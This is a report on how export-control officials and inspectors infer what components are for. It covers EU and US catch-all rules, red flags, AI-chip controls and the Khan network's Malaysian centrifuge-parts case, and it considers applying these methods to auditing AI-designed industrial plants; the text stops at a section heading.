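# Inferring the End Use of Components: Export-Control Methods and the Audit of AI-Designed Industry

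## What it means to ask what a component is for

End-use inference means working out what a part, a machine or a whole plant is for when its owner may be lying. Two groups of officials do most of it. Licensing officers decide under export-control laws whether a seller may send certain goods abroad, and weapons inspectors visit sites that a government has declared peaceful. In this report, "auditor" means anyone who does this work. An auditor has a part to examine and the owner's account of its use, and must decide whether to believe that account, often before anyone has switched the part on.

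### Four questions in one

"What is it for?" combines four questions. Capability is what the part can do, and function is what its designer meant it to do. End use is what the recipient actually does with it, and intent is what someone wants to achieve by that use.

Anyone with a test bench can establish the capability of an ordinary steel pump with an acid-proof lining by running it, measuring the flow and pressure, and checking what acid does to the lining after a month. Its function was set by the engineers who designed it, perhaps for fertiliser works. Its end use is still in the future on the day of the sale, and the buyer may install it in a line that makes fertiliser, pesticide or nerve agent. Intent belongs to people, and the people around one pump can want different things. The plant manager may want to sell pesticide while the ministry that paid for the plant wants a site it can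 convert in wartime.

The answers can differ from one another. A pump with a seized bearing has lost its capability but kept its function, which is why people call it broken. Some things never had the capability to perform their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the example of talismans made to ensure fertility. A brewery pump whose steel happens to withstand acid has a capability its designer never considered. Two pumps from the same production run have the same capability and function, but one can go to a fertiliser works and the other to a weapons plant. At the ministry's site, the end use stays innocent as long as the peace holds, even though the intent never was. An honest wholesaler may sign a truthful form for a pump that the next owner sells to a weapons programme.

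Export law already separates some of these questions. A backgrounder from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on exports of AI software and models describes the legal routes for controlling them. Control lists identify items by technical specification, which is a test of capability. Software that no entry describes can still need a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. This is a test of function, which some states apply more strictly than others. Catch-all controls cover unlisted items because of their end use or end user, the person or organisation that finally uses them. The law considers intent through tests of what the exporter knew.

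Auditors make a mistake when they answer one question and report the result as the answer to another. For example, the finding that a pump could handle the ingredients of a nerve agent is about capability, and it may be just as true of the pumps in many fertiliser works.

### What an object alone can show

Roman dodecahedra suggest that even long study of a part may not settle what it was for. They are hollow copper-alloy objects, 4 to 11 centimetres across, with twelve five-sided faces, a knob at every corner and a round hole of varying width in each face. They date from the second to fourth centuries AD. *Beautifully crafted Roman dodecahedron discovered in Lincoln*, written for The Conversation by a member of the group that dug one up in 2023, puts the number of finds at around 130, mostly from northern Europe and Britain and none from Italy. No known ancient text describes them, and scholars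 have published more than fifty explanations of their purpose.

An object's purpose can remain unclear even when people have full access to it. The Norton Disney History and Archaeology Group recovered the 2023 dodecahedron undamaged from the spot where someone had placed it some 1,700 years before. A metallurgist found that the alloy was 75 per cent copper, 7 per cent tin and 18 per cent lead. Language Log's *New revelations and declarations about dodecahedrons* reprints a statement in which the group still calls the purpose of these objects "extremely unclear". The group argues that they were not measuring devices, because their sizes follow no standard, and not tools, because they show no wear. It also rules out a mundane use, because they took a great deal of skill and metalwork to make, which leaves ritual as its remaining explanation.

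*A Functional Reassessment of Roman Dodecahedra* uses the same features to suggest that the object could have been office equipment for making wax seals. The experimenter pressed softened wax with a 3D-printed replica about 65 mm across and got neat discs with a raised centre that could take a seal. Making ten discs took about five minutes, and their rims were all between 4.0 and 4.5 mm thick, apparently because the corner knobs stop the tool from sinking any further. On this reading, the holes differ in width to suit different cords, and the lack of a standard size reflects regional offices with their own patterns. The absence of wear is only a weak objection, since soft wax would hardly mark bronze. But a seal that the experimenter pressed by hand worked about as well, and the paper claims only that the object could do the job. It makes no claim about what the designer had in mind, so the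 object's function remains an open question.

Both theories also explain why the evidence that would confirm them is missing. People melt wax down and reuse it, so the seals would not have survived. The later empire outlawed magic, as Smithsonian's *Another of Ancient Rome's Mysterious 12-Sided Objects Has Been Found in England* points out, so anyone who used the objects in rituals would have kept quiet. Either theory may be right, but a theory that predicts its own lack of evidence is hard to test. Inspectors face the same difficulty whenever they suspect a hidden weapons programme, because they would expect to find nothing both if there were no programme and if it were well hidden.

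Guggenberger and Leach (2025), in *The Gallo-Roman Dodecahedron and the Receptacle of All Becoming*, look for evidence outside the object. They connect the find-spots in Gaul and Britain with ancient texts on Pythagorean and Platonic philosophy, in which the dodecahedron had a special significance, and with Roman remarks on the Druids' interest in Pythagoras. These connections suggest a possible inspiration for the objects but don't show what they were used for.

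The dodecahedra are an extreme case. Their makers are dead, and any paperwork is gone, along with whatever stood beside the objects when people used them. An auditor normally has staff to question, invoices to read and neighbouring equipment to inspect. However, an auditor may also face deliberate deception, which archaeologists studying the dodecahedra do not.

### Functions and use plans

Two Dutch philosophers of technology, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, have a theory that explains why the object alone falls short. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what they call a use plan: a series of considered actions, some of them on objects, that a person takes to reach a goal. Putting water in the pot, coffee in the filter and so on until there is a fresh cup is a use plan for the pot and for the coffee grounds. Objects have functions only against the background of such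 plans. In their definition, an agent justifiably ascribes the capacity to Φ (to produce some effect) to an item *x* as its function, relative to a use plan *p* and an account *A*, if and only if these conditions hold:

- I: the agent believes that *x* has the capacity to Φ, and that *p* leads to its goals partly because of that capacity.
- C: the agent can justify these beliefs on the basis of *A*.
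- E: the agent has communicated *p* to others and testified to these beliefs, or has received *p* together with testimony that the designer holds them.

The letters stand for intention, causal role and evolution, where evolution means that designers pass plans on to users. For the pump, Φ is moving acid without leaking, *p* is the sequence of steps by which operators make fertiliser with it, and *A* might be the manufacturer's test data. A bench test gives evidence about whether the pump has the capacity, but it does not reveal *p*, and very different plans can use the same capacity. In Houkes and Vermaas's example, aspirin is a painkiller when someone takes a high dose now and then for pain, and a blood thinner when someone takes a low dose every day to prevent clots. A chemist could not tell which of these a tablet was, even from a perfect assay.

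The plan for using an object can change while the object stays the same. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, describes a glue that Spencer Silver developed while looking for a strong adhesive. It was very weak and counted as a failure until another designer thought of removable notes. A grimmer example is the airliners of 11 September 2001, which probably no manufacturer had imagined as flying bombs. On this theory, the people who devised that use were also designers, because designing means constructing a use plan and communicating it, whoever does so.

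The theory has consequences for an inspector who sees only the object, though neither philosopher is writing about inspectors. The inspector can rule out some plans, since no sensible plan for making nerve agent relies on a pump that acid eats through in an hour. But most industrial parts could serve many other plans. To choose among them, the inspector needs evidence of the plan itself, such as manuals, training, orders, the machines on either side, and the people who run them. The owner's statement is also evidence of the plan, but it is testimony from an interested party. Houkes observes that people trust a new car to run because designers made it for that, whereas they trust a five-year-old car because they have driven it. An export official has no such experience of a component at the time of sale, which is a good reason to check again after delivery.

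Other philosophers give plans less weight. Beth Preston, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, separates a thing's proper function, which comes from the reasons people have kept reproducing things of that kind, from its system function, the causal role it plays in some larger system. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but a plate placed under a potted plant has the system function of a saucer. Preston accepts that human intentions play a part but denies that they determine the function.

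This dispute matters most for components, which *Use Plans* (2020), a handbook chapter on the theory, lists among the contested points. An engineer can describe what a valve does for a pump, and what the pump does for a plant, without mentioning anyone's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* gives the usual reply that components malfunction, and that malfunction, on a widely held view, only makes sense as a mismatch between what a thing does and what someone intended it to do.

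For a plant that people designed, both camps imply that an auditor should study what surrounds a component to learn what it is for. Houkes notes that the users of a component are typically the designers of some other artefact, so the plan for a valve is part of the design of the machine around it. Preston's system function is found there too. The camps disagree about a plant whose designer left no recoverable plan. On Preston's account, its parts still have functions that a patient auditor could trace, but on Houkes and Vermaas's account, it is unclear who could justifiably ascribe a function to any of them, since nobody has passed on a plan.

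### Terms for purposes and errors

Five terms come up constantly in work of this kind.

- A dual-use item has both civilian and weapons-related uses. The acid-proof pump suits a fertiliser works and a nerve-agent line.
- The declared purpose is the use that the buyer, owner or designer states, such as "fertiliser production" on an order form.
- A false alarm is a harmless item or plant that the auditor judges to have a harmful purpose. An officer blocks the pump, and a real fertiliser works goes without.
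- A miss is a harmful purpose that the method fails to detect. An officer approves the pump, and it goes into a weapons plant.
- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the purpose really is harmful. If 10 pump orders in 1,000 come from weapons programmes, it is 1 per cent.

At that base rate, an officer who approves every order is right 99 times in 100 but misses every weapon, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a method's worth. Methods that miss fewer weapons also tend to raise more false alarms. An officer who treats capability as proof of end use will flag nearly every dual-use item, while one who treats the declared purpose as proof will raise no false alarms but will miss every buyer who lies competently.

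### From suspicious buyers to AI-designed plants

Export officials and inspectors have long practice in judging what equipment is for without trusting its declared purpose. The proposal to test is that their methods for checking suspicious buyers could also help people audit AI-designed industrial systems (plants, production lines or supply chains in which AI systems made most of the design decisions). Such a design may be opaque, meaning that no responsible person can explain how it works or why it is the way it is. The auditor of an opaque plant, like a weapons inspector, has a declared purpose and a great deal of equipment to examine, but nobody whose explanation can settle what the equipment is for.

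Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of export-control methods with the audit of AI-designed industry. SIPRI examines a separate question, when export controls apply to AI models as goods. The comparison here is therefore an analogy between fields that developed separately. Its main gap is that export officials deal with human buyers and mostly known weapons, while auditors of AI-designed industry may not.

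A human buyer has a motive, a trading history and something to lose. A buyer who lies about a component's purpose has to keep the story consistent across order forms, bank transfers and shipping papers, and officials can look for inconsistencies. In an AI-designed plant, the person who states the purpose may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

The catch-all controls that SIPRI describes cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, along with military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Officials also have a rough idea of what a programme to build such weapons has to buy, and they can compare an order with it. No comparable list exists for the harm an AI-designed plant might do. SIPRI reports a milder form of this difficulty in its own field, where states have not yet agreed which military and security uses of AI deserve especially strict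 control.

The gap affects some of the four questions more than others. An auditor can investigate capability and end use whether a person or an AI drew the plans, because both are facts about equipment and what happens to it. Intent is a fact about minds, and so is function if Houkes and Vermaas are right. The official's experience with human buyers may therefore help very little with those two questions.

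## Catch-all clauses and licences: judging purpose before supply

Export control starts from lists of goods. The European Union's list is in Annex I of its dual-use regulation and covers items ranging from nuclear equipment to lasers, electronics and marine gear. Exporting a listed item from the Union requires an authorisation. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the regulation, the Union bases the list on internationally agreed controls and amends it periodically. A list is quick to use because a seller can compare a product's data sheet with the entries. But the entries describe capability, and a weapons programme can often make do with unlisted goods.

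Some of those goods are too ordinary to list. Libya's secret uranium programme ordered centrifuge parts from a network that had a Malaysian workshop cut them from standard aluminium alloy, and Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) pointed out that the alloy was not a controlled item. Official categories can also be too coarse. *Learning from South Korea* (Stanley-Lockman, 2018) notes that pressure sensors for car tyres and for uranium enrichment share a code number. Other goods are too new to list. Chinese police began using long-range cameras that Duke University had developed with American military research money, and the university said the State Department had cleared the export.

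A longer list would help only a little. SIPRI points out that controlling every widely applicable AI model and data set would seriously disrupt development and trade, and the same is true of controlling every pump and aluminium bar. So governments back up the list with a catch-all clause. Its drafters have to decide who must suspect a harmful end use and how strong the suspicion must be.

### Article 4 of the European regulation

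The main catch-all clause in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) is Article 4. It concerns dual-use items outside Annex I, and three end uses:

- Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and missiles that can deliver them. For the weapons themselves the clause covers handling, maintenance, storage and even detection, as well as development and production.
- A military end use in a country under an arms embargo. The recipient might build the item into military goods, use it as production or test equipment for them, or feed it unfinished into a plant that makes them.
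- Spare parts for military goods that someone has already exported from a member state without permission, or against the terms of a permission.

Embargoes imposed by the European Union, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the United Nations count here. Only some of the items in a shipment need to be for such a use.

The exporter's duties depend on what the exporter and the national authority each know. Suppose a European firm has an order for a version of the acid-proof pump that no entry in Annex I covers. If the national authority informs the firm that the pump is, or may be, for one of the three uses, the firm needs an authorisation. The words "may be" set a low threshold, and Article 4 does not oblige the authority to show the firm its evidence.

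If the authority has said nothing but the firm is aware that the pump is for such a use, the firm must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. This paragraph omits the words "may be", so the firm has no duty to notify if it knows only that such a use is possible.

Each member state of the Union may choose to pass a law that requires an authorisation when the exporter is not aware, but has grounds for suspecting, that an item is or may be for one of the three uses. The same pump order can therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another, so an exporter has to look up the national measures in notices such as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022).

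Once a state imposes a requirement, it must tell its customs service at once. It must also tell the other member states and the Commission about the items and end users, unless the transaction is too sensitive. Those states must give the information due consideration, which makes it harder for a buyer to take a refused order to another member state.

Article 5 applies the same three-step scheme to unlisted cyber-surveillance items, where the concern is their use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. The European Union therefore has a catch-all for a harm that involves no weapon. It could write one because it could name both the harm and the uses that generally carry no such risk, such as billing, marketing and network security.

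### The American rules and the meaning of "knowledge"

In the United States, the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that a US-origin item is subject to end-use and end-user controls even if it is not on the Commerce Control List, the American counterpart of Annex I.

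Those controls are in Part 744. BIS's overview of it begins with nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities. Later sections cover nuclear propulsion at sea, military and military-intelligence uses in certain countries, and making supercomputers and advanced chips. The nuclear section is typical. In an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commerce and Foreign Trade*, it forbids unlicensed exports to most countries if "you know" that someone will use the item "directly or indirectly" in certain nuclear activities.

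Part 744 lets BIS require a licence in two ways that do not depend on what the exporter knew. BIS can put a company on the Entity List, after which sellers need a licence to supply it with the items specified in its entry. Officials then do not have to judge the purpose of every order afresh. BIS can also tell an exporter directly that a licence is necessary, usually in an "is informed" letter. If the goods are already on their way, the exporter may not proceed with the transaction until BIS grants a licence.

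In all other cases the outcome depends on the definition of knowledge. Under that definition, reprinted on the New York University blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, knowledge of a circumstance includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness if the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning others. The standard has been in the export rules since 1996 and in American anti-bribery law since 1988, where it applies to companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid asking where the money goes.

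High probability is a demanding test when most buyers are honest. Let W stand for "the order comes from a weapons programme" and F for some suspicious feature of the order. Then

odds of W given F = odds of W before F × (share of weapons orders with F ÷ share of honest orders with F).

At a base rate of 1 per cent, the odds of a weapons use start at 1 to 99. Suppose that 60 per cent of weapons buyers decline the supplier's installation service, and that 5 per cent of honest buyers do too (both figures are invented). A refusal multiplies the odds by 12, to 12 to 99, which is a probability of about 11 per cent. That is ample reason to ask the buyer a question, but the probability is still far from high. For a weapons use to be as likely as not, a feature would have to be 99 times as common among weapons orders as among honest ones.

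BIS's proposed rule *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have treated a party as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was "more likely than not". The agency maintained that this would change nothing in practice. In its experience, a company that has facts pointing to a weapons use either applies for a licence or drops the sale, and a company without such facts needs no licence under either wording. BIS never put the change into force, and the definition still refers to high probability. The agency's argument suggests that firms act on suspicions far weaker than the legal threshold.

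### Red flags

A red flag is a feature of a transaction that obliges the exporter to ask more before going ahead. Under BIS guidance, the exporter first looks for abnormal circumstances in the information it receives in the normal course of business. If there are none, the exporter may rely on the customer's account and has no duty to investigate it, unless another rule requires otherwise. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about the end use, end user and destination, and then reassess all the information. The sale can go ahead if there is a good explanation. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait for a response.

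A firm can't avoid liability by keeping itself ignorant. BIS warns against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use, and usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows may also count as the firm's knowledge, so firms need a way for sales staff to report doubts to managers.

The published list has 29 flags, up from 12 in 2004. BIS has suspended the newest, which concerns buyers whose owners are on a restricted list, until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Many of the older flags concern the buyer's conduct, such as offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, giving a freight forwarder's address as the final destination, or wanting the product without knowing what it does. Others concern a mismatch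 between the goods and the declared purpose, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, or 120-volt equipment is going to a country that uses 220 volts.

More recent additions need much more technical knowledge. One concerns a chip factory that orders tools too advanced for anything it says it makes. Another applies when a bridge or tunnel connects the buyer's building to one that produces advanced chips. A third applies when a new customer asks for an item that the supplier designed for a former customer now on the Entity List.

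Houkes and Vermaas's idea of a use plan helps to explain why such features are informative. A buyer who really intends to run lasers in a factory needs installation, training, the right voltage and a delivery date. If one of these is missing, the declared plan is incomplete. But such flags work only against a careless cover story, because a buyer who copies an entire honest plan, including the training course, raises none of them.

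### Chips and what a model will be used for

On 13 May 2025 the agency extended this reasoning to goods whose end use lies several steps away. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns the chips that companies use to train AI models. BIS had determined that access to such chips could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, China among them. The statement names three activities that may need a licence when there is knowledge that the resulting model will serve such a use or user:

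- exporting the chips to any party, such as a foreign data-centre company, that the exporter knows will train models for or on behalf of firms with headquarters in those places;
- transferring chips that are already abroad to a new user or a new use of this kind;
- giving support as a US person, under any contract or employment, to training of this kind.

Foreign companies that do such training may also go on the Entity List, even if they have broken no rule.

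The seller of a pump has to judge what the buyer will do with it, but under this statement the seller of a chip has to judge who will rent the chip, whether the tenant will train a model on it, whom the tenant is working for, and what someone will eventually do with a model that doesn't yet exist. The seller can be wrong at each step. A data-centre company may be honest about its own business and still not know what its customers' models are for.

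Lawyers noticed that the statement places a heavy burden on sellers. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that the new guidance, though not a regulation, itself gives exporters "knowledge", so a sale that needed no licence before may need one now. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* treats "for or on behalf of" as close in meaning to "directly or indirectly", which would cover tenants who act through intermediaries.

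In November 2026 the government added a test that is easier to apply. BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop customers from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. It also requires a licence for such chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for certain US-owned recipients.

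A data-centre company can look up where a customer has its headquarters, but it can hardly establish what the customer's model is for. The new test will cover harmless models, and it may miss a customer who hides behind a foreign front company. Regulators seem to have accepted these errors to get a test that companies can apply.

### One application, from stated use to decision

When a listed item or a catch-all clause requires a licence, officials take over from the seller in judging the purpose of the purchase. Suppose a fertiliser company abroad orders 40 acid-proof pumps and the seller applies for a licence.

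A licence application starts with documents that commit the applicant to an account officials can check. According to EUR-Lex, exporters in Europe must give complete information on the end user, the destination and the end use, and an individual authorisation covers one exporter and one end user for up to two years. American applicants must obtain documentary evidence of the transaction, and the law forbids them to misstate or conceal material facts.

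A licensing officer with engineering support then asks whether the declared use is technically plausible. Fertiliser production involves acids, so a corrosion-resistant pump makes sense, but a lining that resists chemicals the declared process doesn't use would need an explanation. The officer may also check whether a list entry covers parts "specially designed" for a controlled item.

The officer can then check the quantity. If the works has eight acid lines and keeps one running pump and one spare on each, it needs 16. The other 24 might be for stock, for a second site or for resale, and the officer can ask which. One of the red flags that BIS publishes is a similar mismatch in military spares, where a customer orders enough parts to service a hundred machines and the exporter knows that the country has two.

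Officials also check the buyer's record. They look for the company and its managers on the restricted lists, compare the order with earlier ones, and consult intelligence that the exporter never sees. Commerce then sends the application to other departments, chiefly those for diplomacy, defence and energy, which may know things about the buyer that Commerce doesn't. The application may be refused, approved, or approved with conditions. For the pumps, the conditions might restrict their use to the named works, forbid resale without permission and require the buyer to admit inspectors.

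A competent liar can pass many of these checks. The buyer can supply consistent papers, declare a process that does need the lining, split 40 pumps among four suppliers in different countries, and use a new front company with no bad record. The procedure still makes lying harder, because the buyer must now build a cover story that holds up under several kinds of comparison.

Officials also have little time for each case. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 120 per working day. Processing took an average of 62 days, compared with 60 the year before and a statutory benchmark of 90. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed only 54 pre-shipment checks on foreign parties, about one for every 565 applications. Officials therefore decide nearly all cases from documents and intelligence, without anyone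 visiting the buyer first.

Licensing figures also depend on more than judgements about purpose. According to the same report, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The periods differ in length and the report is openly partisan, but a change this large resulted more from a new policy on risk than from any discovery about what the buyers were doing.

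South Korea tried to ease the load with AI. After it won contracts in 2009 to build four power reactors in the United Arab Emirates and a research reactor in Jordan, its nuclear control institute had more technical documents than its staff could review. From 2012 the institute developed the Intelligent Export Control Review System, which Stanley-Lockman describes as having three parts. One uses text mining to check whether a document contains controlled technology, another measures how similar two documents are, and the third compares diagrams so that a reviewer can find earlier decisions on nearly the same drawing.

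By 2018 the system still had trouble with different languages, and its parts didn't connect well. Its designers wanted people to keep making the decisions. Stanley-Lockman recommends fixed points at which a human reviewer must sign off, because reviewers may come to depend on reasoning that the software can't explain to them. The system classified documents by their technical content, which is a question of capability rather than purpose, and was only beginning to move towards licensing. It could make decisions more consistent, but it would have trouble telling a lying buyer with a well-written file from an honest one.

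### The workshop in Shah Alam

A case from Malaysia tests the whole scheme. A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment programme, also supplied centrifuge technology to other countries through a network of middlemen, including B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. In 2001 Tahir offered Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) a contract, supposedly for oil and gas components. This was plausible because SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff in a factory in Shah Alam, belonged to a group that served the petroleum industry.

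According to the Inspector General of Police, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer's son whom Tahir had recommended, became SCOPE's full-time technical consultant in April 2002 and set up the machines. On Tinner's advice, the company bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in two common grades from a German firm's subsidiary in Singapore. The order for the parts was a single production run worth about 13 million ringgit. SCOPE sent the finished parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

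On 4 October 2003 officials searched a ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers bound for Libya. Inside were wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The police report lists these parts:

| Part | Number seized |
|---|---|
| Positioner | 10,549 |
| Flange | 4,525 |
| Casing | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 |
| Top end | 1,680 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 |
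| Top spacer | 608 |
| Clamp holder | 400 |
| Total | 25,442 |

Malaysian nuclear experts could not confirm from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The Atomic Energy Licensing Board thought that the parts could fit many industrial or even household devices, and that nobody could assign them a definite use without seeing much more of the assembly. The police thought that identifying their use required first knowing that a secret network was supplying Libya.

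Three different parts came in exactly the same quantity, 2,208, which suggests a plan to build a couple of thousand identical machines, each containing one of each part. This is an inference from the police figures that the police did not draw. The quantities don't identify the machines, and a big order for water-treatment equipment might look similar.

SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industries. The police accepted this. Their account should be treated with some caution, because Malaysia's prime minister had ordered the investigation and, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, his son owned the company. Much of the account also rests on what Tahir told the police, and it gives the number of component types SCOPE made as 14 in one place and 12 in another.

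Several things at the factory might have made an alert manager curious. Tinner took back the drawings each time the workshop finished a component. He said this protected trade secrets, and the staff saw nothing odd in it. Many of them said that he also erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. One consignment had papers for a company in Dubai but went to a different company on Tinner's instructions. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk and his own personnel file.

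The American guidance would probably have called for questions about the changed consignee and the use of a trading company as recipient. But precision-engineering firms often work from confidential drawings, and Dubai is a normal place to ship oilfield equipment. A manager who asked would have heard a plausible answer from the consultant in charge, and the guidance allows a sale once the seller has received one.

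No such guidance bound SCOPE. According to the police, Malaysian law had no provision that controlled the parts. A clause like Article 4 would plainly have covered the end use, but it is unclear who could have triggered it in time. The CIA and MI6 did not approach the Malaysian police until 10 November 2003, three months after the last shipment, so until then the authorities in Kuala Lumpur had nothing to inform SCOPE about. SCOPE said it was not aware of the use. A rule based on grounds for suspicion would have had the best chance of working, but it would have depended on someone in a 30-person workshop doubting their own technical expert.

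Even the officials who caught the shipment may have missed part of it. Tahir told the police that the same ship carried aluminium castings and a dynamo for Libya's centrifuge workshop, and that these went through untouched. If that is true, the searchers found the containers that intelligence had identified but failed to recognise other parts of the same programme nearby.

### When no maker knows the purpose

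Khan's middlemen spread the work over several countries. Some suppliers are thought to have guessed the purpose, but others had no idea, because the parts resembled those for oil drilling or water treatment. Every firm could truthfully have said it knew of no weapons use. A knowledge test applied to each firm separately would find no violation, although the network as a whole was building a uranium enrichment plant.

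Suppose that ten workshops supplying one buyer each notice one feature that is twice as common in weapons orders as in honest ones. Each workshop starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the order is for a weapon and ends with odds of 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 per cent, which is too low to cause concern. If the features were independent, someone who saw all ten would double the odds ten times and reach 1,024 to 99, or about 91 per cent. Real clues from one buyer are seldom independent, because a single cover story shapes them all, so the true gain would be smaller. The pooled evidence could still be decisive, even if each workshop's share of it is negligible.

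In law, one employee's knowledge can count as the company's. SCOPE might therefore have been liable for whatever Tinner knew, but this rule would not have helped anyone detect the scheme, because Tinner was the person hiding it. Only governments can combine knowledge from different companies. They see applications and notifications from many sellers, and European states must share details of their catch-all decisions with one another. An authority that has recognised a pattern can then inform every supplier at once, after which none of them can plead ignorance.

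A knowledge test is therefore most useful against the people at the centre. It makes Tahir liable even if every workshop is innocent, and it leaves suppliers who chose not to ask without an excuse. But if a network has deceived all its suppliers and officials have no intelligence about it, the test barely helps them find it.

It also assumes that somebody knows the end use. In the Khan case, Tahir knew where the parts were going, and investigators could eventually question him. If an AI system divided a design among suppliers and no person had the whole design, there might be nobody whose knowledge the law could test. Export rules have not had to deal with that situation, so this is an extrapolation from how they work.

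### An intelligence task for private firms

Exporters have long objected that catch-all clauses hand firms a job that belongs to intelligence services. Sellers can check an item against a control list, but under a catch-all they must judge a foreign customer's secret intentions without intercepted messages or informants, and they face penalties if a court later decides that the warning signs were there. BIS itself calls industry a "front line of defense". SIPRI adds that some companies and researchers who work with AI may not realise that they are exporters or that a catch-all covers what they send abroad.

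BIS found that 149 businesses applied for licences in 2003 because of what they knew about an end use or end user, and that as many as 106 of them might have been small. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to BIS. A firm that supplies a weapons programme risks such penalties, whereas a firm that turns away a legitimate fertiliser plant loses only the sale. Firms therefore have a reason to err towards refusing legitimate orders, and no official statistic records the orders they decline.

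Firms hold evidence that intelligence services lack, which weakens the objection in one respect. A pump maker knows how many spares a plant normally orders and which questions a real chemical engineer would ask. The American rules also limit the task, because a seller with no red flag has no general duty to investigate. The 2004 proposal would have made explicit that a maker of custom equipment must inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. The agency's exporter services office also offers help, and it answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal year 2025.

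The two systems divide the risk differently. A European firm that is aware of a forbidden use reports it, and the authority decides whether a licence is necessary. An American firm must first decide whether what it has seen amounts to knowledge, and it is liable if it decides wrongly. The 2004 proposal would have offered American firms a safe harbour. If a company reported its red flags before shipment and explained how it had resolved them, BIS would usually have answered within 45 days. If BIS agreed and the company had withheld nothing, the company would have been protected from enforcement over those flags. This would have returned the final judgement of purpose to the government, but the safe harbour never took effect, so the firm must still make that judgement or apply for a licence.

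## What the design of a single part can reveal

A seller who has to judge a buyer's purpose may have little to go on except the material, dimensions and tolerances in the order. From these, an analyst may conclude that the part could serve some use X, which is a finding about capability. The analyst may also conclude that X explains the part better than any other use does, but this is a claim about purpose and requires comparing X with those other uses.

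To conclude that an acid-proof pump was ordered to make nerve agent, an analyst would have to show that a fertiliser plant was unlikely to order a pump with the same lining, size and seals. This requires knowledge of fertiliser plants, but the people who examine suspicious pumps tend to be experts on nerve agent.

### "Specially designed" as a legal test

American export law codifies a version of this distinction. Many entries on the Commerce Control List cover items "specially designed" for some purpose, and since October 2013 exporters have applied a two-step definition of that term. Officials call the steps "catch" and "release".

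The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the entry. It also catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item. BIS illustrates the first rule with an entry that covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A bomber could use a garage-door opener, since it sends a coded signal, but the entry does not cover it because its range is short and its coding is simple. The entry would cover a transmitter with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps. The exporter therefore has to check whether the item has properties that detonating equipment needs and a garage door doesn't, not just whether it could set off a charge.

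The second step releases a part if any one of these conditions holds:

- The government has already classified it as something that needs no "specially designed" test.
- It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar minor item.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part of an unlisted or lightly controlled product that is or was in production.
- Its developer knew that it would go into both controlled products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones.
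- Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product in mind.
- Its developer meant it only for unlisted or lightly controlled products.

The last three conditions concern what the developer intended, and an exporter can rely on them only with documents from the time of development, such as contracts, marketing plans or patent declarations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), the original design intent does not matter for the condition about parts in production. That condition releases a component developed for a tightly controlled product once the same component goes into, say, an ordinary pick-up truck. It also releases a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft if a maker reshapes it only to fit inside a military aircraft, but not if the maker also changes its performance.

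The definition gives exporters a firmer basis than guessing a part's purpose, but it suits sellers who can get the designer's files. When a foreign buyer sends in a drawing for a custom part, the buyer has those files. The releases also help only when the part's other possible use is harmless or nearly so. If a tube might be for a rocket or a uranium centrifuge, both uses are controlled, and the test can't be used to choose between them, as American intelligence agencies had to do in 2001.

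### An order for 60,000 tubes

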